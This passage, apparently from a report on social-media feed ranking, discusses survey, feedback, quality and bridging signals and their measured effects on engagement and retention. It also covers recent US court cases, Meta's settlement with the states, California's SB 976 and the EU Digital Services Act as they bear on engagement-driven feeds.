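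Retention can't enter the formula in the same way, because whether someone returns next month depends on everything they saw. Companies instead look for the weights that raise retention most. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for this. Experiments can try only a few combinations of weights, and in ordinary logs the effect of a post is hard to separate from differences between users. Participants tended to agree, though, that actions that take effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, matter more for retention than quick ones.

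### Surveys

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers in ranking. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta has since published two live tests.

Facebook asked randomly chosen Reels viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests, from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers trained a small model to predict these ratings from the main ranker's existing predictions. The final ranking formula modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

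The better ratings are partly expected, since the ranker was now optimizing for the same survey. The rise in engagement is more informative because it shows that adding a survey term doesn't have to reduce user activity. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people on a large video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether people would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about interests, or about whether the video was worth the time, did not significantly improve it.

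The researchers then trained a model to predict the answer for every user and video. If the predicted probability p of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video's score gets a fixed boost. If p is below 0.38, the score drops by β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Videos in between keep their score because the predictions for them are too uncertain.

| Measure, 14-day test | Change | 95% interval |
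|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Like rate | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |

The gain in sessions is real but small, a fifth of what Meta's largest ranking release for Reels added to Instagram sessions. Bakhshi and colleagues say two weeks are too short to establish any longer-run value to users. They also asked about future use rather than benefit, so a student who would pay to switch off TikTok for everyone could honestly answer "very likely".

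Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is at most one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the millions of clicks and watch times would outweigh so few answers, so the engineers gave the survey its own small set of parameters inside the ranker. The paper reports that satisfaction measures improved in live tests.

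The answers are also skewed. Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half the video, so it misses those who dislike a video at once and skip it. The survey in *Retentive Relevance* appeared whether or not people had skipped. Both Meta teams gave more weight to answers from the kinds of users who seldom respond, but this can't correct for differences that the company doesn't record.

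The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Workshop participants found that people almost always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". "Does this post make you angry?" can also get quite different answers from "Would this post make people angry?"

Surveys about a platform as a whole are much less sensitive to changes in ranking. When Facebook began giving comments and reshares more weight in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A company can more easily measure whether fewer teenagers receive unwanted messages from strangers than whether teenagers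 are happier.

### Controls and negative feedback

Users can also state their preferences directly by muting a topic, blocking an account or pressing "see less". The system can apply these choices as given, or a model can learn from them to predict dislike, and that prediction then enters the score with a negative weight.

Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of people use such controls, apart from following accounts. Low use does not prove that people are content with what they have. When Instagram offered a setting that hides like counts, 0.72% of users turned it on, but 35% left it on when it was on by default.

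Even rare signals can be useful. People on Facebook use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. In 2022 the company trained a model to predict dislike, partly from clicks on the small X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. According to leaked documents, "worth your time" ratings then rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. This is a fairer check than the Reels test because the company judged the model by a different kind of feedback from the kind it was trained on.

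User controls, such as reporting, are easier to game than surveys. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported tweets to benefit their own account or a cause. Platforms respond by capping the influence of reports or by scoring how trustworthy each reporter is. A survey sent to a random sample is harder for organised groups to game, because they cannot choose when to be asked.

### Quality ratings

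An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. Google pays raters to judge search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Other scores come from simple rules, such as whether an account only reposts other people's material. A positive weight on quality moves high-quality items up, usually above items that people would be more likely to click.

The workshop's most important claim is that this often costs engagement at first but raises retention later. The public evidence comes from two companies.

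| Change in ranking | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdback group's after three months |
| Facebook used its full set of quality terms | Impressions about 0.4% lower after one month | Overall activity higher after two years |

Facebook's figures come from a holdback that removed many quality terms for a random group of users. Removing the terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads had the largest effect. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A two-week A/B test would probably have counted against the quality terms at both companies. One likely reason for the reversal is that people slowly learn whether a feed wastes their time, much as Google's users learned whether its ads were worth clicking.

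Both cases are second-hand. The YouTube result is an engineer's account in a book by the investor John Doerr. Facebook's early result comes from a leaked document, and the later one from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error for either case and don't say how large Facebook's eventual gain was. The broader claim that many kinds of quality score raise retention is based on beliefs participants formed from their own companies' experiments. We can't tell from two known successes how often engagement fails to recover after an initial loss.

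A later test in online shopping found no initial loss. In *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search*, Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues (2026) scored Amazon's results pages by how well the products matched the brand a shopper had typed. They weighted each part of the page by the estimated amount a brand match there added to spending over the next 12 weeks. They made these estimates by comparing customers who ran the same search on the same day in the same area but saw pages of different quality. The ranker added the score to predicted revenue and to the chance that the shopper would not abandon the page.

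| One-month test, compared with the old ranker | Revenue | Long-term revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Page weights based on clicks | +0.04% | −0.001% |
| Page weights based on 12-week spending | +0.05% | +0.005% |

These gains can't all be attributed to the quality score, because both new rankers also had better input data than the old one. The two new rankers differ only in their weights, and the difference between their rows is tiny. The long-term figures are presumably forecasts, because a month is too short to observe 12 weeks of spending.

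### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to groups who normally disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans approve of one post, while 50% of each party approve of another. The first post has the higher average across the two parties, 55% against 50%. But a ranker that scores each post by its lower party approval rate ranks the second higher, by 50% to 20%, because strong support from one party can't make up for weak support from the other.

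X uses a version of this idea to choose which Community Notes (corrections written by users) to show under posts. Twitter's researchers found that notes with support from different sides were rated more helpful. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found less bullying around comments that a politically mixed audience approved of.

One of the five alternatives in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X described earlier, tested bridging directly. Stray and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. The system replaced political posts with ones that scored at least 3 with both, giving priority to posts whose lower score of the two was highest. This did not significantly reduce polarisation, and people spent less time on X. The researchers had not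 systematically checked the model's ratings, so the results may reflect the language model more than real approval across parties.

Two other alternatives did reduce polarisation significantly. Adding news from credible sources lowered it by 0.044 SD, but people's reported experience of the platforms got worse by 0.068 SD. The other alternative scored the tone of posts and comments:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

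The first term rewards qualities such as compassion, and the two subtracted terms penalise content such as insults and moral outrage. This version lowered polarisation by 0.042 SD with no significant harm to people's experience. It looks like the best of the five, although the experiment was too small to show that any version beat the others.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experiences worsened partly because the team did not test its rankers on users first. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, because the experiment could not change phone apps or what publishers post. Publishers might also learn to imitate a compassionate tone, which a browser extension could not reveal. Some of the team are now building a version for Bluesky, a smaller social network. Northwestern University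 (2026) reports that more diverse feeds there reduced people's exposure to toxic posts over two months without making the platform less enjoyable. However, people's own behaviour changed only modestly, and Bluesky's users lean left.

### Holdbacks and the *Better Feeds* proposals

Because early losses can turn into gains, a company needs long holdbacks to judge any of these signals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and US policymakers, proposes that every platform:

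- keep holdbacks of at least 12 months running at all times, have an independent auditor check them, and publish the combined results
- disclose the data and weights in its ranking formula, how it measures long-term value to users, and how it judges its own product teams
- let users choose between recommenders, at least one of which aims at long-term value, and give children such a recommender by default.

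The institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this value by what people want on reflection. It treats users' own settings as the best evidence, followed by the accounts they follow, then surveys and predictions based on those surveys. It does not count high engagement alone as evidence. The fewest people provide the most trusted signal, so in practice most platforms would have to rely on surveys. The institute also recommends outside surveys on whether people regret their time on a platform, which could reveal unwanted use that published retention figures would not show.

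In *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute says that most platforms run no holdbacks longer than a quarter, and that small services can't easily spare the users. Suppose 60% of a service's users are active each month, and it holds back 5% of its users. With a million users, it could reliably detect a change of about 0.6 percentage points in the share who are active. With 100 million, it could detect a change of about 0.06 points. Only large platforms could therefore detect the effects of most ranking changes.

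### Paternalism, revenue and competition

Someone at the company has to decide which videos are "trashy", and viewers who enjoy them may reasonably object. Surveys let users judge instead, but the company still picks the question. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Another difficulty is that a depolarising feed may benefit society but be slightly worse for the person reading it.

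The financial cost depends on how much engagement a company gives up. If advertising revenue follows watch time, YouTube's early 0.5% loss would cost $50 million for every $10 billion of quarterly revenue, and the loss lasted less than a quarter. Abandoning engagement ranking costs far more. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook, probably because the normal ranking included quality terms.

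Platform veterans writing in Lawfare argue that critics exaggerate the conflict, because companies that want to last already have to look beyond engagement. The quality terms at YouTube and Facebook support this view. But other changes may reduce engagement without ever making up the loss. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that deliberately making Pinterest's recommendations more varied cut clicks and saves by more than 1%. Pinterest had more success when it trained its system on which saved items people returned to. This raised long-term retention in a test on 24 million users. Returning to a saved item is still a form of engagement, though a more deliberate one than a click.

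When a company makes its feed less engaging, competitors that don't can take its users' time during the months before any gain in retention appears. A patient company can accept this if retention eventually rises, but its staff may not be able to wait. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that many companies tie performance reviews closely to engagement, so a team that removes annoying notifications may have to report lower engagement at the end of the quarter. If a change helps users but never raises retention, even a patient company is at a disadvantage unless its competitors have to make the same change.

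## What do courts and regulators demand of engagement-driven feeds?

Courts and regulators can impose the same limits on competing platforms, so that none loses users by acting alone. So far, most legal demands restrict how long minors use a feed, which features it has and whether it is personalised. They leave companies largely free to decide what a ranker should maximise.

### What juries heard about time spent

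In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to both as a child, and the jury awarded her $6 million. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes. Google said it would appeal and that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network.

Much of the evidence concerned internal goals. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. A 2022 document listed "milestones" for daily Instagram use that rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to set goals for time spent but had changed its approach. He described the milestones as a check on performance for senior managers, not as goals.

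The distinction may not matter much to a team that launches models. A rise from 40 minutes to 46 is 15%, about as much as 28 launches that each add 0.5%. If managers check progress against that figure, the team has a reason to prefer the ranker that adds time, whatever the figure is called. But the documents don't show how much weight time spent had in any particular launch decision, or that time spent caused the plaintiff's problems.

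That same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about child sexual exploitation and what Meta had told the public about safety, so it is less relevant to ranking. Meta disputed both verdicts.

A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against several platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

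### Meta's settlement with the states

In 2023, a group of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. The trial of four states' claims began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

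Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $12 billion of the roughly $17 billion settlement is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. Even the full sum, which would be paid over ten years, equals only about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

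The restrictions also tighten if the rivals join, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Only a parent can lift the two limits in the table.

| Default for users under 18 | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |

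Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, silence notifications at night and during school hours, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised.

The settlement terms described by the Attorney General and by Bansal and Hendrix do not stop Meta from ranking posts by predicted engagement or from setting engagement goals for its staff. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll either.

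The non-personalised feed may change little because it is an option rather than the default, and few people turned on Instagram's setting for hiding like counts. Some people who try a chronological feed also prefer the ranked one. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), Larry Magid, a safety advocate who sits on Meta advisory councils, says he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back.

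An independent auditor will have the access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents needed to check that Meta is carrying out the terms. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Since no known term covers ranking goals, the auditor may have no reason to examine them. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, welcomed the independent check but said that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

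Supporters of the settlement include Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, who expects the option to turn off algorithmic feeds and the limits on notifications to reduce compulsive use. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law objects that the settlement relies too much on parents and does not address default algorithms designed to keep children on the platform. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants "effectiveness obligations", under which Meta would be judged by results rather than by the tools it offers.

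Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports that the judge approved the settlement and lists privacy and free-speech objections. Checking ages may threaten privacy, and a statute requiring some of the changes might violate the First Amendment, though Meta could agree to them voluntarily. Meta's obligations under the settlement end after ten years.

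### California's law on feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, known as SB 976, goes further than the settlement on personalisation. It has three main provisions on feeds, which Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, sets out:

- A platform may not give a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent.
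- A tool that is on by default limits a minor to one hour a day of such feeds unless a parent changes it.
- Parents can make a non-personalised feed the default.

From January 2027, platforms must also check whether their Californian users are adults.

This law defines an addictive feed as one that selects posts using information about the user, such as viewing history, regardless of what the ranker maximises. A feed would therefore need consent to use a teenager's history to predict which videos the teenager would later call worthwhile. Showing every teenager the day's most-clicked videos would not require consent, even though such a feed ranks entirely by engagement.

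TikTok, Meta and Google challenged the law in November 2025. On August 5, 2026, Davila refused to block the feed provisions (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Later that month, he refused to suspend the provisions during the companies' appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (order quoted in MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to block enforcement (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in early November.

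### Is a ranked feed speech?

The companies argue that choosing posts for each user is editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of stories. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the US Supreme Court in 2024 treated platforms' decisions about what content to allow as protected expression. TikTok adds that users need it to select videos for them, because US users uploaded more than 7 billion in 2025 and nobody could sort through them all. Meta says the law would make its apps "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026).

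Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive but held that personalisation is different. As Stanciuc (2026) summarises the argument in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts encouraging self-harm, but it recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good. On this view, such a feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests.

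EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) calls it a blow to both the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content they seem to enjoy.

The judge's distinction works best for a ranker that predicts only engagement, but real ranking scores often contain other terms. When YouTube lowered the score of "trashy" videos, it built a judgement about quality into the same formula that predicts clicks. People also choose the weights. Facebook decided that a significant comment was worth 30 likes, which affected what kinds of posts spread. California can reply that Facebook chose those weights to get people to interact more, not to express a view. Even so, a court may find it harder to treat a feed as simply reflecting what users do if quality counts for a lot in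 its score.

The companies' other main defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a blog post by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out a tension between the two defences. If a recommendation is the platform's own contribution and not its users' content, Section 230 may not cover it, but the First Amendment should then protect it as the platform's speech. Davila's ruling raises the possibility that neither defence applies.

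Courts have blocked other parts of SB 976, including its limits on notifications and its requirement that platforms publish how many minors use them. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit also blocked its rule on like counts because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. Meta's settlement with the states nevertheless includes versions of the notification limits and the like-count rule.

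### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers adults as well as minors. It requires online platforms, other than those run by small companies, to explain the main factors that their recommenders use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have three further duties that bear directly on feeds:

- The platform must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.
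- At least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect, it must assess risks such as harm to minors or to mental well-being. It must then reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing its recommender.
- It must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results, although it may remove confidential information.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, as much as the guaranteed part of the US settlement.

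The first case about addictive design that the Commission concluded was against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission also opened an investigation in May 2024 into whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

In February 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had overlooked signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It suggested TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok rejected the finding.

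### Which demands could change how a company judges a model?

| Legal approach | Example | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit time | Two hours a day in Meta's settlement | Rank by engagement within the limit |
| Limit features | The Commission's objection to infinite scroll | Launch whichever ranker holds people longest without the feature |
| Require another feed | Non-profiled option in the EU, parental consent in California | Maximise engagement for everyone who keeps the personalised feed |
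| Require measurement and disclosure | Risk assessments and audits in the EU | Choose its own measures, subject to outside review |

A time limit reduces the reward for making a feed more engaging. Suppose three teenagers would use Meta's apps for 30, 90 and 180 minutes a day, and a new ranker would increase each one's use by 10%.

| Daily limit | Average with the old ranker | Average with the new ranker | Gain |
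|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 minutes | 110 minutes | 10% |
| Two hours | 80 minutes | 84 minutes | 5% |
| One hour | 50 minutes | 51 minutes | 2% |

The company no longer gains from keeping the heaviest user on for longer, but the new ranker still wins the A/B test. If parents lifted the limit, the company would regain part of the benefit from longer use.

Limits on features apply equally to both groups in an A/B test, so they need not change which ranker wins. But they could make time spent a better measure of what people want. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user with a moreishness of 0.80 watches four unwanted videos per session. If removing autoplay cut moreishness to 0.50, the user would watch one unwanted video.

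A right to switch to a different feed puts pressure on a company only if enough people use it. California's consent rule is stronger than an option in a menu, because a platform needs a parent's consent before it can personalise a teenager's feed. The platform therefore has a reason to care what parents think of the feed, which engagement metrics don't measure.

Duties to measure harm affect the launch decision most directly. A platform that must track minors' use at night and answer to a regulator for it could make night-time use a guardrail metric. A ranker that raised total watch time mainly by keeping teenagers up late would then fail. The EU's law does not prescribe such a metric, though, and a company that chooses its own measures can choose ones that rarely show a problem.

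A prescribed measure can also fail to serve its purpose. Meta's settlement requires it to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta could meet that target with quick replies that solve nothing, unless the auditor also checks what happened to the content. Lawsuits may discourage measurement altogether, because an internal study of compulsive use can become evidence against the company that commissioned it.
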